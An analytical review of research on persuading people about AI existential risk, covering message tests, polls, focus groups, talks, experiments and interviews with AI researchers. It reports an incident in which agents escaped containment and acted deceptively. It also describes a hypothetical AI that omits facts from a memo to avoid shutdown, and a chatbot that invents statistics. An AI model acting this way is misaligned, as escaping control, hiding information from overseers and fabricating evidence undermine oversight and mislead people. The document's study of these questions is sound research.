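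Every question produces exactly one best and one worst choice, so if all 18 messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero. This would be true whether all 18 were excellent or none would persuade anyone to act.

Chance is a much smaller problem here than in the AI Impacts poll. For a typical message, which people pick as best a quarter of the time and as worst equally often, the standard error of the score is only about 0.02. This figure allows for the fact that one person's repeated verdicts on a message are far from independent, but weighting the answers would raise it slightly. A gap of 0.1 between two messages would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

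### Jobs first, existential risk last

Trippenbach and colleagues averaged the scores of the three messages in each theme. Jobs had the highest average, and children also scored very well. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest score, and the researchers think worries about global security raised it. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and existential risk had the lowest average.

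Each theme had only three messages, so one message could change the theme's average a lot. One mental health message did especially badly: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The other two mental health messages averaged zero, so the theme's average was a third of this message's score. If it scored −0.30, the theme averaged −0.10. Scores varied least among messages about children, which suggests that their success didn't depend on a particular phrase. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme generally mattered more than its framing.

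They write in their abstract that existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary on the think tank's website, repeats this. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a communications practitioner's proposal for a body to research AI safety messages, also cites it as a finding about every demographic group. But in the detailed results, existential risk was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

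Age and politics also affected how the other themes ranked. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality, while messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Even people without children ranked messages about children second.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk does badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The researchers admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these reasons applies to AI. The first also fits their own results poorly. Weapons of mass destruction kill people in enormous numbers, yet that theme did better than inequality. The theme of children was one of the two strongest, even though participants in focus groups about it kept bringing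 up two teenagers who had died by suicide.

Personal experience is a better explanation. Most people have seen pictures of Hiroshima, and any parent can imagine losing a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar point about *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion. Many of its viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

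### How much a low rank tells us

Suppose a message about jobs would get 20 people in a hundred to sign a petition, and a message about extinction would get 19. If everyone finds the jobs message slightly more compelling, they will choose it every time the two appear together. MaxDiff measures how consistently people prefer one message to another, so a tiny preference that everyone shares can produce a very large gap in scores. Existential risk could therefore come last in the test and still persuade many people.

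Ordinary polls give some reason to think that people worry about losing control of AI roughly as much as they worry about the two winning themes, jobs and relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several polls in which about 60% of people are concerned about losing control. In Seismic's own survey of five countries, from June 2025, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Perhaps people are worried about losing control but see nothing to do about it, or perhaps the three messages about existential risk were not very good; the scores can't show which.

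A researcher could better measure how persuasive each message is by asking, after each set of four, whether all, some or none of them would make the respondent act. She could also include a message that gives no reason for alarm, like the text about music in the AI Impacts poll. If existential risk scored well above that message, its last place among the six themes would be much weaker evidence that it fails to persuade people.

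The test also asked about action rather than belief, and it relied on what people said they would do. This makes its clearest winner, jobs, a little doubtful. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. Because respondents in the MaxDiff test had to choose something, they may have chosen the subject they cared about most rather than the one most likely to make them act.

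This may have changed since, or people may think differently about their own jobs than about the economy. According to Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 79% of Americans worry that the government has no plan for managing the loss of entire industries. People who want the government to have a plan have at least some reason to contact a politician.

Another limit is that the themes were competing problems, and only three of the 18 messages were about existential risk, so a campaigner can learn little from the result about which argument for existential risk to use. The weapons of mass destruction theme comes closest to an argument on the AI Impacts list, catastrophic tools, which also did fairly well in that poll. The match is loose, though, because a message about weapons can alarm someone who never thinks of extinction.

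The organisations behind the study also had a position before they ran it. The Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge*, published three months before the message test, already stressed that people care about AI because of their children, relationships, jobs and mental health. The organisations want campaigners to start with everyday harms and use the resulting pressure to win rules that would also help against catastrophic risks, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that such a campaign could stall at shallow measures such as age limits on chatbots.

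None of this makes the result wrong, and a large effect of the theme would be hard to produce by accident. But researchers who expect a theme to fail may unintentionally write weaker messages for it. The test would be more convincing if people who believe in warning about extinction wrote the three messages on that theme.

### Asking about each message separately

In January 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, published *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), which reports a test without forced choices. The survey covered almost 6,200 Americans, many of them in six states chosen for their politics. Respondents read five unattributed quotations from well-known people, in random order, and said whether they agreed with each.

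| Speaker | Claim | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and installs a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will bring enormous gains through faster scientific progress | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House adviser on AI | America should cut red tape so that its AI companies win | 35% |
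| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

The Pope's lead shows a weakness of this design. Hardly anyone is against moral discernment, so agreeing commits a respondent to very little. Hawley's much harsher claim got less agreement, but it might be more likely to make someone call a politician. None of the five quotations mentioned extinction.

In the same survey, Toscano and Stone did ask when AI companies should face major fines or penalties. 69% said they should if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% if a chatbot convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide. People evidently don't dismiss a rogue AI as fantasy when given a specific case. But a power cut is far less severe than the end of humanity, and a person can favour a fine without thinking the event is likely.

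Toscano and Stone also ran a randomised experiment. Each respondent heard about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI, and said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Candidates who wanted companies to be liable for harm to children gained support from both Trump and Harris voters. Because assignment was random, the positions probably caused the difference in answers, but Toscano and Stone advise some scepticism about whether people would really change their vote.

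The Institute for Family Studies names no outside funder for the survey. The institute had already campaigned against federal laws that would stop states from regulating AI, so its results, like Seismic's, support a position it held beforehand.

Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* combines focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults with real-time testing of five messages about policy. Its main conclusion is that the British public already has firm and largely protective views on AI.

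### The Hugging Face incident in dial tests

Focus groups can show how people react to a longer argument, unlike tests of one-sentence messages. In a dial test, researchers can also see which sentences in a script win or lose the audience's support. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August.

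Engagious, an American research firm, expected it would have to start with problems people already cared about, such as jobs and harm to children, before bringing up catastrophe. Its July script then argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

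Between the rounds, more details came out about the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had escaped from the closed environment meant to contain them and had behaved deceptively.

For the August round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of these events, and it reports a sizable persuasive effect on both sides. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They no longer saw the dangers described later in the script as implausible scaremongering, and several compared the story to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.

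One reason may be that the account depends less on trusting the people who run AI companies. In Seismic's five-country survey, 42% thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Someone who distrusts Altman has little reason to believe his warnings and might take them for advertising. Expert opinion also did poorly in the AI Impacts poll, but probably more because the text gave a low figure than because people distrusted the experts.

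The incident also gave people a precedent for AI catastrophe, which had been missing before. Seismic ran its MaxDiff test nine months earlier, so the test's messages about existential risk could not mention the incident. A new test might well give a different result, though a message about the Hugging Face incident would still compete with messages about jobs and children.

The comparison between July and August is weak evidence about the story's own effect. Engagious had rewritten other parts of the script too. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly because users didn't think it was true of themselves, and argued instead that AI is dehumanising, which did better. It also admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction, which may have pre-empted some sceptics' objections. And it didn't assign participants to the two scripts at random, so the August groups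 may have been easier to persuade. News coverage is a less likely explanation, because most participants hadn't heard the news.

Engagious published neither dial scores nor the number of participants, so "sizable" is its own judgment. It also doesn't name a client or funder. Such groups are usually small, and one horrified person can easily influence the others in a discussion.

A stronger design would test the executives' warnings and the Hugging Face story at the same time, randomly assigning each person to see one of them. This is easier online than in focus groups. Political scientists at the University of Zurich, for example, ran three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about catastrophic AI risk, and others read about present dangers. Groups that large would reveal even a modest difference between two messages.

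It is also unclear how much the story changed anyone's mind. A person can go from finding a catastrophe absurd to finding it possible while her p(doom) rises only from 0.1% to 1%.

Engagious also tested an opposing script, which promised great advances in health, food production and the economy. Participants mostly didn't believe it, but Engagious describes the script's arguments as weak, so this was hardly a fair test. A campaign that used the Hugging Face story would probably face stronger objections.

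Someone who mainly wants regulation may not have needed the story. In the July round, participants supported all six policies Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The policies in its recommended message include government tests of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents, and a switch to turn off an AI system in a crisis. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some of the men also feared that China would ignore any limits America set on itself, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government was competent to enforce them.

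## Talks, articles and debates measured before and after

A few researchers have asked people about the risk before and after a talk, a long article or a debate. These formats have room for evidence and answers to objections, unlike a four-line argument or a one-sentence message. The most detailed results come from a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026.

The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He summarised the book's case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then interviewed him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human data. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before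 and After a Public Event* how people's estimates changed.

### Who moved at Harvard

About 180 people came to the event. Of these, 129 answered the survey beforehand and 113 answered it afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 people. The main question used AI Impacts' wording about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but added the assumption that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. The mean p(doom) rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer after the event, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one.

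People who had heard less about the subject moved more.

| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The one remaining person had heard nothing at all.)

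If you picked ten of the 89 people at random, there would be only about a 1.5% chance of missing all 29 who went up, so luck is a poor explanation for why none of the ten experts did. They had probably heard most of the case before. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were also better placed to appreciate the counterarguments. That might explain the two who went down, though two people are too few to need much explanation.

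But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone whose view had just changed a lot might look back and decide she had known very little, which would exaggerate the pattern.

Before the talk, the newcomers gave about the same estimates as everyone else. Their high starting figures can't have come from studying the arguments, so they probably came from whatever led them to attend a talk about a book with that title. In the matched group, 93% already agreed with the CAIS statement on extinction, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. The result is therefore weak evidence of how sceptics would respond to the talk, since they could change their views more but may be less willing to.

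The survey had no control group either, so part of the rise may be a demand effect, although responses were anonymous. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk.

The answers came in seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and the three in the middle were each 20 points wide. Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the 6.4-point rise in the mean is rather approximate, for the same reason as with the buttons in the AI Impacts poll. Small shifts across a boundary can't explain all of that rise, though. If nobody had moved by more than one range, the mean could have risen by at most 5.8 points, so at least a few people moved further.

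People also became more confident in their answers. The share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%, and those whose p(doom) rose tended to gain confidence too. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. This is some evidence of that, but a listener who wanted to please the speaker could have raised both their p(doom) and their stated confidence.

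### A ratio of 3,734 to 1

For the rise in p(doom), Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734:1. It would be easy to read this as a measure of how strong Soares's case was, but it compares two accounts of the 35 people who moved. In one account, each of them was as likely to go up as down. In the other, each had a 29 in 35 chance of going up, which is the proportion who did. The ratio is

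(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734.

So the observed split is 3,734 times as likely under the second account. The calculation doesn't account for the 54 people whose answers stayed the same, or for how much the others changed theirs. If all 29 had risen from 50% to 51%, on a survey precise enough to record the change, the ratio would have been the same. With twice as many people and the same proportions, it would have been about 14 million to one, although the talk would have been no more persuasive.

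The second account's figure of 29 in 35 also comes from the data it is supposed to explain, which inflates the ratio in its favor. If we instead treat every possible chance of moving up as equally plausible before seeing the data, the ratio falls to about 590:1, which is still very good evidence that people were more likely to move up than down.

The strength of an argument is the factor by which it multiplies a person's odds. The group's average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. This is only a rough guide to the talk's strength, because it is calculated from averages and most people in the group didn't change their answers.

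### Articles and videos

The earliest tests of this kind used ordinary journalism. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes a study by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce such risks. In December 2022, 500 Americans and Dutch people each read or watched one of ten items, 50 people per item. The items included a 500-word Vox article, a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

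That is about five times the rise in the AI Impacts poll, where people read a few lines. The longer material may have contributed to the larger rise, but so may the timing. ChatGPT had been out for only weeks, and before participants saw any material, about 7% mentioned AI when asked what might cause human extinction. The argument was new to nearly all of them, as it was to the newcomers at Harvard.

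Georgiadis also measured the share of people who afterwards ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction, or mentioned it for the first time. The share averaged 40% and ranged from 26% to 64% by item. This is weaker evidence, because there was no control group. People who have just watched a video about AI will think of AI, and a video about another possible cause, such as volcanoes, would presumably have a similar effect. Georgiadis didn't measure how long the effects lasted, though Otto cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

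In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test with seven new items and 350 Americans. Every item raised the mean estimate, and the largest rise, 11 points, came from a *Time* article by Yudkowsky, who wanted to shut AI development down. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade better, because more than 80% of readers had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with under 60% for Fox News. But another *Time* article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised the estimate by only about 4 points, and a Fox News video raised it as much as the item from *The Economist*.

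These differences may be due to chance. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, as assumed for the AI Impacts poll, seven equally persuasive items with 50 readers each would typically show a gap of nearly six points between the highest and lowest average change. The observed gap was about seven points.

Noah Wilson reported much higher figures from a smaller pilot in *Effective AI Outreach*. He recruited 80 people online and 20 friends and relatives, and gave each person one of four texts at random. They spent about three minutes on the whole survey, including reading the text. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

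In the AI Impacts poll, only 20% of people gave a higher p(doom) after reading. Much of the difference from Wilson's result must come from the question. Wilson asked people whether the text had affected their concern, without measuring it beforehand. That question invites them to say yes, and he offered three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less". People are also not very good at reporting how much they have changed. There was no control text, so we can't tell how many would have claimed to be more concerned after reading about an unrelated topic, such as music.

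The four texts can at least be compared with each other, since all of them faced the same question.

| Text | Average time | Average change in concern (−1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Story of a gradual loss of control | 4 min 11 s | 1.88 |
| Experts are worried | 1 min 37 s | 1.52 |
| The eight-year-old who inherits a company | 3 min 11 s | 1.36 |
| AI takes goals literally and seeks resources | 3 min 5 s | 1.24 |

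With 25 readers per text, chance could easily produce gaps of this size, as Wilson acknowledges. Expert opinion came second here but last in the AI Impacts poll, where the figure of 5% probably pulled people's estimates down. Wilson's text also mentioned 5%, but nobody asked its readers for a number, so a reader who started at 20% could still say that so many worried scientists had made her more concerned.

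### The vote at the Munk Debate

At Harvard, Soares faced criticism in the form of questions, which he could answer. At Canada's Munk Debate on 22 June 2023, half the debaters were sceptics. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't.

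Before the Munk Debate on artificial intelligence, 67% of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark, and 92% said they were open to changing their minds. Karl von Wendt, a writer who strongly favoured Bengio and Tegmark, reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system broke down at the end, so people voted later by email. He adds that the organisers first showed 61% in favour and later corrected this to 64%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the official result as a three-point swing to the sceptics.

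Six days after the event, Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. The three-point swing doesn't show this, because it would have been the same if 20% had switched to Bengio's side and 23% to LeCun's. We also don't know how many people sent an email, or whether they resembled those who voted in the hall. And because the resolution doesn't specify a probability, people's estimates of the risk can change a lot without changing their votes, as with agreement with the CAIS statement.

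The debate is therefore very weak evidence that the sceptics persuaded anyone. It is somewhat better evidence that two famous scientists, with most of an evening to make their case, did not win over a large part of the undecided. Von Wendt, who calls his explanation speculative, thinks LeCun may have looked like the moderate between Mitchell, who dismissed the risk entirely, and the two scientists who feared it. He also thinks the sceptics' points were easier to follow, for instance that people have always been afraid of new technology.

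One commenter under his post thought LeCun and Mitchell had the better arguments but still moved towards Bengio's view, mostly because the sceptics made only points the commenter already knew. The experts at Harvard may have kept their views because they, too, already knew the arguments they heard.

### Randomised experiments

A randomised comparison group removes some of these doubts. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used one in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* to test the common complaint that warnings of extinction draw attention away from problems such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses.

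Three experiments between February and June 2024 involved 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short opening texts about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would not differ between groups.

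The existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, roughly equivalent to one reader in four moving up a point. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points. This was a smaller share of the range, and it was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run.

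There was no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read headlines about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, which narrowly missed statistical significance after the same adjustment. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher. With or without the headlines, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

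This is good evidence that a person can take in a warning about extinction and still worry about bias. It answers only part of the complaint, because a respondent can rate both dangers highly, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. The control group also read nothing, so part of the rise could come from just having thought about AI. And five headlines present much less than a full argument.

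For a master's degree at Oxford, Johanna Roniger ran an experiment in which 1,200 Americans were given an article about existential risk in a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone, or a control text. The fearful article raised perceived risk most, while the hopeful one increased support for regulation most, apparently because it made regulation seem likely to work. So the text that changes beliefs most may not win the most support for a policy. Roniger wrote the articles herself and accepts that they differed in more than emotion. She would like to see a study that questions people both before and after they read.

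In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read a randomly chosen passage by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. The article is a better control than no text, because its readers also spent a few minutes thinking about AI.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people before and after they read one of several packets, including a "Doomsday" packet. It excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which removes people who only skimmed. But if one packet is harder than the others, more of its readers will fail, and the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

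No randomised trial seems to have tested a chatbot that argues for AI risk. Mikhail Samin built one and reported ratings of it in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (2025). On a scale that ended at "Completely changed my mind", 24 people gave it a median of 5, apparently out of 10. The raters chose to respond, and at least one gave a zero because they already agreed. A forum user found that the bot had cited a 69% figure and a quotation that were not in the paper it named. Samin replied that the bot does invent such details, but that nearly all its conversations are about the arguments themselves. An invented statistic can persuade as well as a true one, so a trial of the bot would have to check what it told people.

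### Which part did the work

Some premises persuade people only when presented together. A person who hears that AI systems might have bad goals may think that nobody would release such a system, and a person who hears that companies are racing may wonder what the harm is. Someone who hears both has an answer to each doubt. A poll that showed each person only one of these premises would record both as unpersuasive. Surveying people before and after a talk that includes both can measure their combined effect, and can also test whether people still hold the view after hearing an objection and a reply.

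When a whole talk or article is tested at once, nobody can tell which part was responsible for the result. Soares's talk, his replies and the audience's questions all came between the same two surveys. Wilson meant each of his texts to represent one argument, but his story of gradual loss of control also includes systems nobody understands, companies afraid of their competitors, AIs that learn to hide their thefts, and a closing picture of humans and AIs as two species. Even if the story's high score is real, nobody can attribute it to any one of these elements.

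Readers of the Observatory's first study had the same trouble with the CNN clip about Hawking, which did especially well. One commenter under Otto's post attributed this to Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another pointed out that an article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well, and that most of the clip was an interview with the documentary maker James Barrat, who speaks very smoothly.

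To find out which parts of a case persuade people, a researcher has to test them separately. *Just the Facts* (2026) does this for conversations in which an AI system tries to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants have the full conversation and others get a single tailored message, which shows whether the exchange matters. Others are told beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds, and a control group chats with it about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs. An experiment on AI risk could likewise give everyone the same recorded talk, except that a random half would not hear the reply about language models learning from human data. The difference between the halves would show how much that reply persuades people who have heard everything else, which may be much more or much less than it persuades people who hear it alone.

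## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers

AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers are best known for their estimates of the risk, but since 2016 they have also included a question about an argument by Stuart Russell. Russell wrote in 2014 that with a highly advanced AI system "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", a point he also illustrates with King Midas. Respondents read a summary of his argument and say whether it points at an important problem.

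In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 41% of respondents called the alignment problem a very important problem, and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. 57% thought it was harder or much harder than other problems in AI, up from 33% in the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

The questions barely changed between surveys, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The respondents changed somewhat more. The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to researchers who had recently published at two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICML (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022), and later surveys drew on more conferences and journals. Still, a 24-point rise is large, and one plausible reason for it is that by 2023 many researchers had tried to get a language model to do what they wanted.

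Researchers were much less keen to work on the problem. In 2016, 63% thought working on it was less valuable than working on other AI problems, and in 2023 respondents still didn't generally think it was more valuable. They could think this and still call the problem important, because a year's work on a very hard problem may achieve little or come too early to be useful.

The 54% of researchers who agreed with Russell that the problem is at least very important were accepting a premise about goals, but not necessarily that AI poses an existential risk. A recommendation system that maximises clicks, for example, already gives people what they click on instead of what they want, but hardly anyone expects it to cause human extinction.

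AI Impacts' fourth survey, from December 2024, included a related question about scenarios over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 46% of researchers thought powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. This is lower than the 54% for the other question, but the two questions are too different to show a decline.

### Two arguments in 97 interviews

Interviews can show why a researcher rejects an argument, which a multiple-choice question can't. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five on recommendation. The interviewees' median age was about 30, and 38 were PhD students.

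Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to", and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Nobody knows how to turn such instructions into a formula that a system can optimise, and perhaps nobody ever will.

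The second argument was about instrumental incentives, the intermediate aims that almost any goal gives an agent reason to pursue. Suppose the AI chief executive has to submit a one-page memo to get human approval for its plans. It notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, so it leaves some information out of the memo. Gates stressed that nobody has given this system a drive to survive. It avoids being switched off because it can't maximise profit otherwise, and the argument is that this is dangerous too.

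*analyze transcripts*, a statistical report on the interviews, gives the number of researchers who called each argument valid or invalid at any point.

| | Alignment problem | Instrumental incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Gave some answer | 95 | 91 |
| Called it valid at some point | 55 | 55 |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 | 51 |
| Did both (at least) | 18 | 15 |

Of those who answered, 58% called the alignment argument valid and 61% called it invalid. The figures add up to more than 100% because at least 18 people did both within an hour, and some of them presumably changed their minds as they talked.

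Other respondents may have been answering different parts of the question, since each argument combines a prediction with a claim that the predicted outcome is dangerous. An engineer could agree that no complex system does *exactly* what its designers intended and still not see why that would be a catastrophe. Her opinion could be recorded as "valid" or "invalid" depending on which part she answered first.

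The counts are also rough. One person assigned most of the labels to the transcripts, and Gates didn't check them all. Gates recruited by cold email, without mentioning AI safety, which should have reduced the bias towards people who already cared about it. But the response rate was very low, and Gates thinks this favoured friendly people, who may be more inclined to agree with an interviewer.

### Why researchers disagreed

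The most common objections to the alignment argument were these:

- Researchers will solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI.
- Humans have alignment problems too, so AI may be no worse.
- Developers will test their systems and fix any faults before release.
- Nobody will design an objective that causes the problem.
- Alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

Most of these objections accept that systems can have the wrong goals but deny that the fault would last long enough to do great harm. Engineering faults usually don't, and the reply is a good one for faults that show up early. It is weaker if a system behaves well only while somebody is testing it. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 also counts against the objection about testing, because the agents did the damage during the test.

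Researchers mostly objected to the instrumental incentives argument by saying that nobody would design a system's objective in this way, or that people or other AI systems would supervise it. The first objection seems to miss part of the argument. In Gates's example, the designers asked only for profit within certain limits, and the incentive to avoid shutdown came from that goal. A better objection is that designers could add a strong penalty for resisting shutdown, though they would have to define "resisting" well enough to cover an incomplete memo.

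Seventeen researchers brought up misuse of AI as the bigger problem, and eleven thought AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Both groups could accept Gates's two arguments in full, because believing that another danger is greater does not contradict their premises.

Views also varied by research area. Among computer vision researchers, 57% never called the alignment argument valid, compared with 18% of those who worked on safety in existing systems and related topics. Each group had at most about 20 members, so only large gaps like this one deserve much attention.

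### Half of them reported a lasting effect

On 29 July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new actions in their work.

This is one of the few results in this field that covers more than a few minutes. The polls and talks described above mostly measured people again on the same day. With a reply rate of 95%, the figure also depends little on who chose to answer.

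But the question allowed only a yes or no answer, so the responses don't show which beliefs had changed or in which direction. A researcher could truthfully have answered yes after deciding that the arguments were worse than she'd supposed, or after simply learning that the subject existed. Of the 19 who said at the end of the interview that they hadn't changed their minds about anything, about seven later reported a lasting effect.

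Researchers who accepted an argument were not consistently more likely to report a lasting effect. Among those who had called the alignment argument valid, 45% reported one, compared with about 60% of everyone else. For the instrumental incentives argument, the figures were 54% and about 47%. Chance could explain both differences. The interviews may have affected researchers by giving them a new topic to think about, whether or not they found the arguments convincing.

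Gates had no comparison group, and the email came from the person who had spent an hour talking to the researchers, so some may have said yes out of politeness. Politeness less easily explains the 15% who reported new actions, because an action is a more specific claim, but Gates had no independent check on these reports.

Researchers' stated interest in working on alignment was a poor guide to what they later reported doing. During the interviews, 13 were potentially interested. Eleven of these answered the follow-up, and none had taken any new action. The 12 researchers who had taken new action had all either turned the idea down or given no recorded answer. This could still be luck, because if each of the 11 had the overall 15% chance of acting, none of them would act about one time in six.

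### Four readings for 111 experts

Severin Field based part of the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* on 42 of Gates's interviews. He used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from them, and turned the nine most common into statements for experts to agree or disagree with. He invited 1,090 people, and 111 responded. Most of those invited were NeurIPS authors, but he also invited about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where he did the study.

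The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and reflect respondents' answers before they had read anything. AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
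| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
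| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, so the averages probably come from only seven people. The safety researchers differ widely from the other respondents on the off switch and on whether the risks are overstated, but hardly at all on self-preservation drives, which are closer to a premise of the argument about agents.

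Each person rated the statements, spent up to five minutes reading one of the four texts, and then rated the statements again. Russell's text was "Myths and Moonshine", apparently the 2014 essay that AI Impacts summarises in its own question. Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" is mainly about other technologies, and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describes a vivid near-future scenario. The *WIRED* article was the baseline.

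None of the texts produced a statistically significant change, though people agreed slightly less that the risks are overstated and slightly more that researchers should be concerned. Field concludes that the experts' views are stable, and suggests that people may be defensive or find it hard to change their minds.

The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. Assuming individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the standard error of the difference between two texts would be about 0.24 points. Field could then have reliably detected only differences of roughly 0.7 points or more. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines moved the public by less than 0.3 on a five-point scale, and Field's experiment would usually have missed an effect of that size. Another 24 people dropped out by the end of the reading stage, and if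 one text annoyed sceptics into leaving, the remaining groups would no longer have been comparable.

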